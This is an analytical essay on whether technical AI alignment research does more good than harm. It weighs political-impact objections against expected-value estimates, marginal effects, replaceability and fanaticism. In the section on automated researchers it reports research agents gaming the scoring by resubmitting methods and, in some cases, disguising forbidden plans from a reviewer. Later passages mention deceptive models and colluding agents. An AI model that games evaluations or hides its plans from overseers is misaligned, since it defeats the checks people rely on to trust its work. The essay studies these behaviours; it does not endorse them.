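# Does AI alignment research do more good than harm? Estimating its expected impact when one project changes little in politics

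## The question and the two opposing arguments

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend or value. In its best-known product, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to train the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Alignment is part of the larger field of AI safety research, which also includes interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and testing systems for dangerous abilities. People disagree about whether alignment research does more good than harm, and some of the doubters take the dangers of AI very seriously.

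Suppose a researcher could spend the next two years on a method that makes AI systems follow their developers' intentions more reliably. A critic argues that she shouldn't, because even if the method works, the same few companies will control the same systems, and governments will regulate them, or fail to, for the same reasons as before. The researcher answers that the method is worth two years of work if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe even slightly. Both can be right, because the critic is talking about how much the project would change politics, while the researcher is talking about how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

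The *first-order effect* of her project is the direct, intended one, that AI systems behave better than they would have. A *second-order effect* happens when other people react to the research, such as when a company ships a product sooner or a regulator relaxes. *Political outcomes* are what governments, firms and publics decide about AI, and the resulting distribution of power and wealth. The critic is talking about political outcomes and the researcher about the first-order effect.

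Work on "value alignment", or alignment with human values, usually separates a normative question (which values?) from a technical one (how does a system come to follow them?). *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) cautions that this split obscures how the two interact. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and counts institutions for oversight and public challenge among the things alignment requires. A definition that wide already includes politics, so the objection that alignment leaves politics out applies only to the technical part. From here on, "alignment research" means that technical part.

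*Expected impact* puts all the effects on one scale. Take every possible result, multiply its value by its probability, add these up, and subtract the same sum for a world in which the project never happened:

$$\text{expected impact} = \sum_i \left(p_i^{\text{with}} - p_i^{\text{without}}\right) v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of result $i$, and the two $p_i$ are its probabilities with and without the project. Subtracting one from the other counts only the difference the project makes. If another laboratory would have published the same method six months later, the researcher can claim credit only for the six months. The sum can be well above zero even when the most likely result is that nothing changes. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, an essay on the discussion forum of the effective altruism movement, concedes that most of the value comes from outside the median scenario,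 so the work will probably look less impressive in hindsight.

That essay also estimated the average effect per researcher, but a commenter pointed out that someone choosing a career needs the marginal effect, the difference that one more person makes. The essay gave the whole community of alignment researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster, in scenarios where AI would otherwise be misaligned and safety work plausibly matters, and divided that by the expected number of researchers. The chance that 500 people avert disaster is probably a lot more than half the chance that 1,000 people do.

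The author accepted the point and corrected for diminishing returns, with each further researcher contributing less than the one before, along an exponential curve. The steepness depends on how much of the field's chance of success would remain if the field were half its size. If half the field would keep 80% of that chance, the newest researcher adds only about 18% of the average. With 1,000 researchers and a 10% chance, that means roughly 18 parts per million (ppm) instead of 100 ppm. Another commenter doubted that anyone can determine the shape of such a curve, since a well-built organisation might succeed where a handful of brilliant people could not. This objection is fair, and it means the marginal figure could in principle exceed the average one.

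### The critic's argument

In premises, the critic's case runs like this:

1. The largest harms from AI depend on political decisions: who may build the systems, who owns them, who answers for the damage.
2. One line of technical alignment work hardly moves those decisions.
3. So the value of that work is negligible.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) supports the claim that politics decides the outcome by drawing a comparison with climate change. It argues that emissions continue even though the technologies to cut them exist and renewables cost less than fossil fuels, because the real barriers are "social, economic, and political". The comparison supports the critics less than it seems to, since decades of engineering made renewables cheap, and this makes a political solution easier to imagine. The complaint dates back to at least 2023, when critics writing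 in the journal *Science* called the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety inadequate. The Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?* reproduces the passage.

A defender can grant that one project, like nearly any single project in any field, hardly moves political decisions. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a harm can depend on both a political decision and the behaviour of a system. Let $d$ be the probability that somebody deploys a dangerously powerful system, and $m$ the probability that the system, once deployed, goes catastrophically wrong. The probability of catastrophe is then $d \times m$. If politics fixes $d$ but the researcher's method lowers $m$ by a small amount $\Delta$, the probability of catastrophe still falls by $d \times \Delta$. If anything, the method matters most when $d$ is high, meaning that politics has already failed.

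The critic has a stronger argument about harms that well-behaved systems cause. A company whose obedient AI does a large share of the world's work will be very powerful, however well that AI is aligned. But the critic still has to be careful about how much to conclude from such harms. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that harms can emerge from societies full of aligned systems, but denies that alignment research lacks value.

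So the premises support a small impact, but not zero impact, at least for harms that need both a bad decision and a bad system. To conclude that the impact is zero, the critic also has to claim that the method will change no system that matters, either because nobody will adopt it or because somebody else would have produced it by the same time.

To conclude that the expected impact is negative, the critic must also argue that the work has harmful second-order effects that outweigh its direct benefit. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites critics who hold that talk of "misaligned" AI as a danger to human survival helps developers evade accountability. According to *When is AI safety research harmful?*, a developer may accept more risk than society should, and safety research may lower the risk just enough for the developer to deploy a system that is still far too risky for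 everyone else. David Krueger makes a related point in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, where he says that nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a partly aligned one is useful enough to make money and still not trustworthy. In the notation above, all of these arguments claim that $d$ rises when $m$ falls.

The argument that alignment research creates a false sense of security is in some tension with the premise that research hardly affects decisions. If one project is too small to change what a government does, it's presumably also too small to make that government complacent. A critic can coherently reply that some decisions are easier to influence than others, since a useful technique might easily affect when a firm releases its next product but barely change ownership or regulation. But that is a claim about how firms behave, and it needs its own evidence.

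### The defender's argument

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, gives a compact version of the case for the defence. His paper is mainly about whether humanity should want superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field) to arrive sooner or later, and the defence of safety research comes near the end, among his recommendations. Reconstructed as premises:

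1. Advanced AI has a real chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.
2. Alignment research lowers that chance.
3. The loss would be so large that even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth more than the research costs.
4. The research is unlikely to backfire.
5. So its expected impact is positive.

To estimate the danger, McAleese draws on two expert surveys and the philosopher Toby Ord. One survey found an average estimate of 18% for an existential catastrophe, and the other found a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. Ord puts the risk at about 10% this century, after allowing for the effort people will make to reduce it. McAleese would have put the risk at 50% if superintelligence had arrived in 2022. He guesses that each year of alignment research lowers it by about one percentage point, so solving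 the problem would take roughly fifty years.

He calls these numbers very uncertain and says they only need to be right to within an order of magnitude. That's reasonable for comparing AI with asteroids and nuclear war, as he does, but less reasonable for judging one project. The percentage point is an estimate for the whole field over a year, and dividing it by the number of researchers would again give only an average effect.

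Critics often say that the premise about stakes rests on *longtermism*, the view that our effect on the far future matters most. Some defences do rely on it heavily. A commenter on the career essay noted that its larger figures are due in large part to the enormous value it gives to future generations. But the premise can stand without longtermism. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments can instead use standard cost-benefit analysis to make the case for preventing catastrophe.

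The stakes are so large that it looks very hard to avoid concluding that AI safety work has high expected value. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimates the effect of one additional early-career researcher from assumptions about AI risk, tractability and replaceability (whether somebody else would have done the job), and finds a high lower bound even on assumptions chosen to suit AI sceptics. It also warns that one figure has no traceable source and that others are probably wrong, so the calculation illustrates the reasoning better than it measures the effect.

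Critics who say the research does harm deny the remaining premise, the one about backfiring. McAleese applies a demanding standard here, recommending "robustly positive" actions, which are very likely to be beneficial across a wide range of scenarios. Speeding up AI fails this test. Slowing it down isn't safe either, since delay might let other dangerous technologies arrive first, or let computing hardware become so cheap that many more groups could build a superintelligence. He concludes in a single sentence that safety research passes, because it reduces existential risk and is "unlikely to backfire and increase existential risk".

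He gives no argument for the second half of that sentence, although the same part of the paper warns that one missed consideration can turn a well-meant action into a harmful one. His own model implies that if a year of alignment work is worth a percentage point, research that brings superintelligence a year closer loses about a point, but he doesn't apply this to safety research. Nielsen (2025) contends in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

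The career essay originally said that safety research seemed unlikely to have unexpected consequences bad enough to outweigh the good ones. A commenter replied that the field may give decision-makers a false sense of safety, draw people into building more capable AI, spread dangerous information, or fix the small failures that would otherwise have taught society to be careful. The author then softened the passage to say that such consequences might outweigh the benefits, but would have to be very bad to do so because extinction is at stake.

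This argument doesn't quite work, because the research might also raise the probability of extinction, and a 1 ppm increase would do as much harm as a 1 ppm decrease would do good. High stakes magnify the effect of any net change in probability, but they don't determine whether that change is a rise or a fall.

### Three different verdicts

People who say that alignment research "doesn't help" may mean that it does nothing, that it does harm, or that it does less good than something else. These claims are easy to confuse. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* quotes one critic, Dai, who says alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise" instead of making progress on long-term harms. This criticism combines the claim that such work achieves nothing for safety with the claim that it helps companies build products, which may or may not be harmful.

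The verdicts call for different responses. If a project does nothing, only the money and time spent on it are lost, and a funder should ask whether "nothing" means the most likely result or the expected one. Most single projects in any field probably change very little, but their expected impact can still be clearly positive. If a project does harm, the researcher should stop even if she has nothing better to do with the two years.

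Alignment research can be excellent and still do less good than something else. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* says that opportunities to fund technical safety research look significantly better than in 2021, but still considers capacity-building, which means bringing more people into the field, badly underrated. It argues that someone who recruits one equally talented friend nearly doubles their lifetime impact, which is only a benefit if the direct work has value. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* objects that longtermism and effective altruism handle the social and political effects of AI poorly and attract outsized resources. The objection about resources concerns how a budget is divided, so it would still apply if every alignment project did some good.

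Estimates in favour of alignment work often leave out this comparison. A commenter told the career essay's author that a very high absolute value for alignment work shouldn't settle the choice between alignment, biosecurity and AI policy. The author agreed, and explained that the essay was meant to compare alignment work with an ordinary academic career. The answer will also depend on the person, since a gifted mathematician may have no talent for lobbying.

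An estimate that can distinguish between the verdicts starts with the project's direct effect, which is how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe after allowing for the chance that the method fails, goes unused or duplicates other work. It then adds or subtracts the project's political effects, and subtracts any harm from bringing dangerous capabilities forward and the extra risk that developers take because their systems seem safer. The total, in parts per million, is then compared with that of the next-best use of the same two years.

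## Estimating the direct effect of one project

The researcher with two years to spend can break the direct effect of her project into four numbers and multiply them:

$$\text{direct effect} = P(\text{usable result}) \times P(\text{nobody else finds it in time}) \times P(\text{developers adopt it}) \times \text{fall in } P(\text{catastrophe})$$

Take an invented example. She gives herself a 5% chance of producing a usable method and a 20% chance that nobody else would have found it in time. If both hold, she thinks there is a 40% chance that developers adopt it, and that adoption would lower the probability of existential catastrophe by half a percentage point. Then

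$$0.05 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 \times 0.005 = 0.00002$$

or 20 ppm, which is one chance in 50,000. Without the last number the product is 0.4%, so on her own figures there is a 99.6% chance that the project has no direct effect at all.

To estimate the chance of a usable method, she can list similar projects that began three to five years ago and count how many produced something that people outside the original group later used. The list has to include projects that never led to a paper, because the published ones are mostly the successes.

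The fall in the probability of catastrophe is harder to estimate because there is no record of past extinctions to consult, but she can break it into parts. If the total risk is 10%, a quarter of it comes from models that deceive their developers, and her method would prevent a fifth of those cases, the fall is 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.005, or half a percentage point. She can check this against McAleese's guess that a year of work by the whole field lowers the risk by about one percentage point. By that standard her method, if it succeeds, would lower the risk about as much as half a year of the whole field's work. That's a lot to claim for one method, though perhaps not absurd for one that works and that developers use.

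Adoption depends on how much computing power the method needs, whether it makes the model worse at other things, and how well it fits developers' existing training process. Who adopts it also matters, because the risk may hardly fall if the most careful company uses the method and the most reckless one doesn't. The 40% therefore has to refer to the developers whose systems would otherwise have gone wrong.

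The number people most often get wrong is probably the chance that nobody else would have found the method before someone deploys the system it would have made safer. It's easy to leave this number out, which amounts to setting it at 100% and would raise the estimate from 20 ppm to 100 ppm. A researcher knows her own plans in detail but often learns of her rivals' plans only when they publish. Even a field that is short of people can have three groups working on the same promising idea. This weakens the argument in the career essay from the effective altruism forum that replaceability matters less in alignment than in most fields because there is so much room to grow.

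The four numbers also depend on one another, because an easy idea is more likely to work and more likely to occur to somebody else. Suppose she thinks her idea is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it's easy, it has a 9% chance of working and a 5% chance of being hers alone. If it's hard, the chances are 1% and 35%. The averages are 5% and 20%, as in the example, and their product is 1%. But she should multiply within each case before averaging, which gives 0.4% and lowers the direct effect from 20 ppm to 8 ppm. She can avoid this error by estimating each number on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. The 20% in the example is already such an estimate, since it is the chance that nobody else would have found her method, given that it works.

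Even then the result is rough. If each number could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the product could lie anywhere from about 1 to 320 ppm. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, so a range of 5 to 80 ppm is more reasonable.

### Average and marginal effect

The career essay's first estimate divided the whole field's effect equally among its researchers. This is the first of five mistakes in "moral mathematics" that the philosopher Derek Parfit listed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

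In Parfit's example, flood water threatens a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform provide just enough weight to lift them out. You could be one of the four, but a fifth person is ready to take your place, and you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. Going elsewhere raises the number of survivors from 100 to 110, because the miners are rescued either way. Joining looks better only if you credit yourself with a quarter of the miners, which gives 25 lives against ten. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also rejects dividing credit this way, because a person's share of a total has no particular connection to what that person's act changed.

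In research, the marginal effect is usually smaller than the average because the first people in a field take the most promising problems and later arrivals increasingly duplicate one another. On the exponential curve that the essay's author used to correct for this, $n$ researchers have a chance of success

$$F(n) = A\left(1 - e^{-kn}\right)$$

where $A$ is the highest chance the field could ever reach and $k$ sets how fast returns diminish. In a field of $N$ people the average contribution is $F(N)/N$, while the newest person adds about $A k e^{-kN}$. If a field half the size would keep a share $r$ of the full field's chance, then $e^{-kN/2} = (1-r)/r$, and the rest follows. For the earlier case of 1,000 researchers and a 10% chance of success, the results are:

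| Share of its chance that half the field would keep | Effect of the newest researcher |
|---|---|
| 50% (no diminishing returns) | 100 ppm |
| 60% | 65 ppm |
| 70% | 38 ppm |
| 80% | 18 ppm |
| 90% | 5 ppm |

Nobody has measured that share, and between 60% and 90% the answer changes twelvefold.

The commenter who objected to the essay's average preferred to think in doublings, with each doubling of all the work done so far lowering the remaining risk by perhaps 5 to 10%. We can use this to check the estimate for the invented project. If the field has put in 5,000 researcher-years, the remaining risk is 10%, and she adds two years, her contribution is about 3 to 6 ppm. An estimate of 20 ppm therefore implies that her project is three to seven times as good as a typical two years of extra work. It may be, since another commenter strongly believed that a handful of people will account for most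 of the impact in AI safety. But if she relies on the higher figure, she should be able to point to something that makes her project unusual.

She shouldn't correct the 20 ppm itself for diminishing returns. The chance that nobody else would have found the method already accounts for much of the duplication that makes the marginal researcher less valuable, so a second correction would count it twice.

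### What human researchers add when AI systems do the research

AI systems, as well as other people, might now find the method first. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an AI agent that, with minimal human help, repairs safety failures in language models, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and some jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a broader test.

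They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and power seeking, and for each one a small model that anyone can download. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the company Anthropic, then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any score. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate evaluator tested the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

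$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which drops to zero if a method leaves even one benchmark unimproved. They weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on benchmark data. Chen and colleagues also threw out any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

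For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They mostly held up in tests with Petri, a tool that runs a model through simulated conversations meant to bring out bad behaviour.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising a method for the same benchmarks. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Human ideas didn't help the agents as starting points, since 30 runs that began from one did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

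The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had one attempt and no feedback, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it was partly luck. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six people's ideas, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

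The study also included a preliminary test on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, spent about 60 hours creating training data for it. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive for so few examples, but the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

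Anthropic's blog post about the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is more accurate because the agents needed something to measure. When they had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't generalise. Benchmarks are also only a proxy for how a model behaves in use, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

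Much of alignment research has no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about tasks that have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a far more capable model, and combining many pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions. They argue that AI agents will make mistakes on these tasks that reviewers miss, partly because training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the others. In most sciences a later experiment would expose the error, but here developers might already have deployed a dangerous system by then. The August results don't test this argument about future systems, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that are easy to score.

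A newer paper, *Aligning Autoresearch* (30 October 2026), finds that people still play a pivotal role in directing research agents, particularly in coming up with ideas. The task there was to create benchmarks, whereas Chen and colleagues gave their agents the benchmarks and asked for better scores. Both this result and the earlier finding that agents don't need human ideas could hold if agents are already good at improving a measure but still need help deciding what to measure. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) concludes that a large supply of automated experiments raises the priority of work that complements them, especially better specification of what to measure. He also warns that developers who optimise for their best available measures could end up with worse alignment than if they had followed their own judgement about how to train.

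The chance that nobody else would find her method in time therefore depends heavily on the kind of method. If it's a training recipe that raises scores on existing benchmarks, a few agents might find it in a weekend, and 20% could easily become 2%, which would reduce the direct effect to 2 ppm. If she is working out how to tell whether a model has hidden goals, 20% is easier to defend, and she can use agents herself to run more experiments, which might raise her 5% chance of success. This could change quickly. *AI #193*, a November 2026 issue of the newsletter thezvi, quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing for a public share offering that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

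### Whether a tiny effect is negligible

An effect of twenty parts per million is not negligible just because it is tiny. The four remaining mistakes on Parfit's list are all ways of dismissing an effect because it is small. People ignore what a set of acts does together if no single act makes a difference. They also ignore small chances, small effects on large numbers of people, and effects too slight for anyone to perceive.

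The mistake about small chances matters most here. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, answered two essays which claimed that a utilitarian should ignore very tiny chances, and would therefore have no reason to vote. He took an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. The expected value of voting for the better candidate is then

$$\frac{\text{average benefit per American} \times \text{number of Americans}}{100 \text{ million}} - \text{cost of voting}$$

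There were about 230 million Americans at the time, so the first term is more than twice the benefit to an average citizen. The chance is tiny, but enough people would benefit to make up for it, and the same is true of the research project. If the catastrophe is human extinction, 20 ppm of eight billion people is 160,000 lives in expectation, not counting people who aren't yet alive.

The researcher can also misjudge whether somebody else would find her method if she ignores sets of acts. Suppose three groups are close to finding the same method, and each reasons that the other two will find it anyway. Each is right that its own work makes little difference, but if all three stop, nobody finds the method. So she has to estimate what the other groups will do, including the chance that they stop for the same reason she would.

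Kagan offers a more general defence of small contributions. His example is buying a chicken. A butcher doesn't order a new bird for every one he sells, so a single purchase usually changes nothing. But there must be some number $T$ such that every $T$th purchase triggers an order for another $T$ chickens. A customer who has no idea where the count stands has a $1/T$ chance of triggering that order:

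$$\frac{1}{T} \times T = 1$$

The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one chicken, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird individually. If this reasoning always held, a defender of alignment research could infer the expected effect of one person from the average effect of the field.

Budolfson (2018) shows in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that it doesn't. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, one purchase has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering 5,000 extra shirts, so its expected effect is one shirt. But anyone who knows Richard's sales knows that this month's total almost certainly won't land exactly on the threshold. If monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard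 deviation of 500, the chance is about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of buying a shirt is less than a millionth of a shirt. The unsold stock is a buffer between one customer's purchase and Richard's production. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains, including the one for chicken, have buffers too.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, replies by asking how many people would have to change their behaviour to get past such a buffer. If a hundred extra customers also have almost no chance of reaching Richard's threshold, then buying shirts to affect production is as pointless for the hundred as for one. A critic who appeals to buffers therefore can't easily limit the objection to single alignment projects. If one more researcher is useless because the field is nowhere near a threshold, another hundred may be useless too, and the objection then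 applies to expanding the field at all.

Whether alignment research has buffers like Richard's depends on how much anyone knows about the threshold. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), another post on the blog, explains that Budolfson's argument needs information that makes us unusually confident of being far from the threshold. We have that information about the T-shirts, but nobody has it about the number of results needed to make a very capable AI system safe. If that number is equally likely to be anything up to 10,000, and the field hasn't reached it yet, the next result has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching it. With that much uncertainty, the expected effect of one more result is again close to Kagan's average.

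In some parts of the field, though, the buffers are easy to see. The automated researchers produced roughly 150 methods for a single failure, and a developer would want only the best, so another decent method would add nothing unless it was better than all of those. A researcher who can see that her project is of this kind can't justify using the field's average as her estimate, however uncertain the field's overall prospects are. This is a reason to estimate a project's effect from its details, as in the 20 ppm estimate. Budolfson's argument gives no reason to round such an estimate down to zero.

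### Small probabilities of enormous stakes

Another objection is that we shouldn't act on such expected-value calculations even if the arithmetic is right. In the thought experiment called *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to give you a thousand happy years in return. You don't believe him, so he raises the offer to a trillion years, and then to whatever number makes the expected value favourable. If you maximise expected value and aren't certain he is lying, it seems that he can always name a number large enough to get the wallet. *Fanaticism* is the general view that for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, some outcome is so much better that it is worth choosing at that probability over the guarantee. Critics of alignment research sometimes say that it rests on this kind of reasoning, with preventing extinction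 in place of the promised years.

One way to resist the mugger is to say that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point his larger promises add almost nothing. This implies that, at a large enough scale, another billion lives hardly matter. Another way is to believe him less the more he promises, since a liar can make a large promise as easily as a small one. This may well be right about muggers, but it doesn't prove that the probability always falls fast enough to offset the larger payoff.

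The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but proposed cut-offs differ enormously. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets his near 1 in 2 quadrillion. Gradual trades are also a problem for any cut-off. Most people would accept a 1% relative reduction in the chance of success if the number of lives at stake grew a thousandfold. After about 2,300 such trades, the chance is 1 in 10 billion. Someone who rejects fanaticism has to say that one of those trades was a mistake, or that a series of improvements can leave you worse off. Some philosophers find that harder to believe than fanaticism.

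An effect of 20 ppm, or 1 in 50,000, is small enough to ignore by Buffon's standard, which sets the cut-off at 1 in 10,000, but it is far above Monton's cut-off. Even under Buffon's standard, the answer depends on how one describes the gamble. The project has a 0.4% chance, or 1 in 250, of leading to a method that developers use and nobody else would have supplied, and Buffon wouldn't ignore that. It's also hard to see why the cut-off should apply to each project separately. If the effects simply added up, a thousand projects with a direct effect of 20 ppm each would lower the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points, and a funder who dismissed them one at a time would dismiss the entire reduction.

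Ordinary practice also conflicts with Buffon's view. People wear seat belts on journeys where the chance of a fatal crash is far below 1 in 50,000, and Parfit's voter has a chance of making a difference 2,000 times smaller than the researcher's, yet nobody calls either of them a fanatic. The case for the researcher's project doesn't require unlimited stakes either. Saving 160,000 lives in expectation is a great deal for two years of work, provided that the 20 ppm estimate is about right and side effects don't cancel the benefit.

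The charge of fanaticism is fairer against arguments that rely on the far future. The career essay suggests that anyone who wants to disregard futures in which humanity spreads through the universe must give them a probability of less than about 1 in $10^{50}$. Such an argument would still hold if the project's direct effect were a trillion times smaller, and it would support almost any other project with some conceivable influence on extinction. A defender who leaves those futures out gets a smaller total, but her conclusion is more sensitive to evidence. If agents proved able to find the method in a weekend, her estimate would fall from 160,000 lives to 16,000, and she might do better to work on something else.

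## What successful alignment would change in politics

The estimate of 20 ppm assumes that humanity is safe whenever the researcher's method stops an AI system from causing a catastrophe. But a world full of well-behaved AI could still end up under a permanent dictatorship, or with an economy that doesn't need most people. Either could count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity could lose most of its prospects even if nobody died. Her method might also make such outcomes more likely, since a dictator wants AI that does what he intends. The estimate therefore needs two corrections, one for political catastrophes that would happen anyway and one for those the method makes more likely.

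### Who receives a result and what they do with it

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2024 that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, including advances in alignment. Even when a technique works as intended, whether it helps or harms depends on who uses it and for what purpose. His examples are three properties that most people want in an AI system. An obedient system will help a user who wants to build a dangerous AI, for instance by writing the code. Interpretability lets developers see what they are building, which helps them build the next model faster and may intensify the race between companies. A truthful system gives correct answers to everyone, including someone who asks how to build an unsafe AI.

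Critch concludes that researchers need a *social model*, an explicit account of who will receive their results and what those people will do with them. The researcher with two years to spend could start with the few companies that train the largest models, the smaller developers who copy published methods, and the governments that can give orders to both. She would then ask what each of them could do with more obedient systems that they can't do now. Critch doesn't rank research areas by safety and says he has no trick for avoiding the work of thinking this through. (He also claims that alignment advances almost always bring powerful AI closer, which is a separate cost.)

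He had tried a version of this exercise four years earlier. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) described 29 directions of technical research that might help humanity survive, with a short section on the possible side effects of each. They included directions that might do harm, because leaving them out would have produced "a very empty document". The side effects are warnings about what might happen, and Critch and Krueger call their method of assessing them very far from mature. Nobody could turn such a list into an estimate in parts per million. But it does make a researcher think about misuse before she has a result to defend, which was unusual in computer science at the time.

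ARCHES also sorts research by how many people and AI systems are involved, from one person instructing one system to many people instructing many systems. The researcher's method belongs with the one-person, one-system case because it makes a system follow its developer's intentions. Most of the political problems arise when many people who want different things each have capable systems working for them.

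A commenter replied to Critch that making AI more obedient can still help in expectation, because it lowers the total risk if uncontrollable AI is much more dangerous than AI that obeys the wrong people. Another commenter agreed that hardly any human misuse could be worse than an out-of-control superintelligence, but thought that most futures with controllable AI still end with humanity nearly extinct and a few people ruling the survivors.

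The first commenter is right about the arithmetic, but the reply itself depends on a social model. The claim that obeying the wrong people is the smaller danger is a prediction about who will control AI and how they will behave. Still, the reply shows that a rough model may be enough. The researcher doesn't have to predict every use of her method if she can tell whether the harmful uses are anywhere near as important as the benefit.

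The answer also varies between projects. Another commenter wanted to exempt work that strengthens safety culture, such as public demonstrations of how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards. Someone pointed out that such work is clearly good only if the results are public, because a private company could use the same knowledge to remove safeguards quietly.

### Why aligned parts need not make a safe society

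Großmann argues more generally that technical success would leave society exposed. He claims that alignment is not well defined, cannot be solved, and would not be sufficient even if it were solved.

He thinks alignment is not well defined because people's values conflict, nobody can observe another person's intentions directly, and values change. AI may itself change those values, which he calls *performative target shift*. People who spend years working with AI agents may come to accept AI making decisions they would once have made themselves, and the same systems would then count as better aligned.

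He also warns against calling a system misaligned just because the results were bad. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. People at the time might reasonably have considered this aligned behaviour. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone judging by results would have to call the old system misaligned, and "misaligned" would then mean little more than "something went wrong". For the same reason, defenders of alignment should not count every political disaster as an alignment failure that more research would have prevented.

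Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that no general procedure can guarantee that a complex system will meet its target in every situation it may encounter. Verifying even simple properties of common neural networks is NP-complete, so in the worst case the computation quickly becomes impractical as the network grows. Training doesn't provide a guarantee either, because it rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want. He grants that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

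This barely weakens the researcher's estimate, which assumes only that her method makes a catastrophe less likely. Großmann also argues against settling for "less likely", because rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day. That is a good reason not to stop at a low failure rate, but a method that halves the rate still prevents 500 failures a day.

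The claim that alignment is not sufficient matters most for politics. According to this claim, things could still go wrong even if every AI system met a target that everybody had agreed on.

One possibility is that systems change the world they learn from. Großmann's example is software that directs police patrols. Officers record more crime in the places they visit, and the software, doing the job it was given at every step, learns from those records and sends still more officers to the same places. Ensign and colleagues found that this loop can run out of control even when the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

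Harmless acts can also add up to a harmful one. A small group of hackers might give up on a target because it runs on software they don't know. An aligned assistant could explain the architecture, interpret some logs and adapt existing code. It may reasonably do each of these for any user, but together they could be enough for the attack to succeed. Many institutions also depend on some tasks being tedious. People could always send a public body hundreds of objections or applications, but few had the time. With AI, they can quickly produce enough to overwhelm an office that was set up to handle what people could write without it.

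Großmann then turns to experiments in which several AI agents interact:

- De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default position on an issue. They found that pressure to conform can push a whole population of agents to the opposite position.
- Shen and colleagues compared individual systems with organisations of several agents, using models trained on the written principles that Anthropic sets for Claude. The organisations were better at reaching business goals and worse on ethical criteria.
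- Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a common goal and let them communicate in private. Nobody told them to collude, but they could end up pursuing conflicting goals, and the group did worse. Their discussions about colluding didn't always lead them to do it.
- Bajaj and colleagues changed the order in which agents interacted and kept the models and prompts the same. This alone could substantially alter what the group decided.

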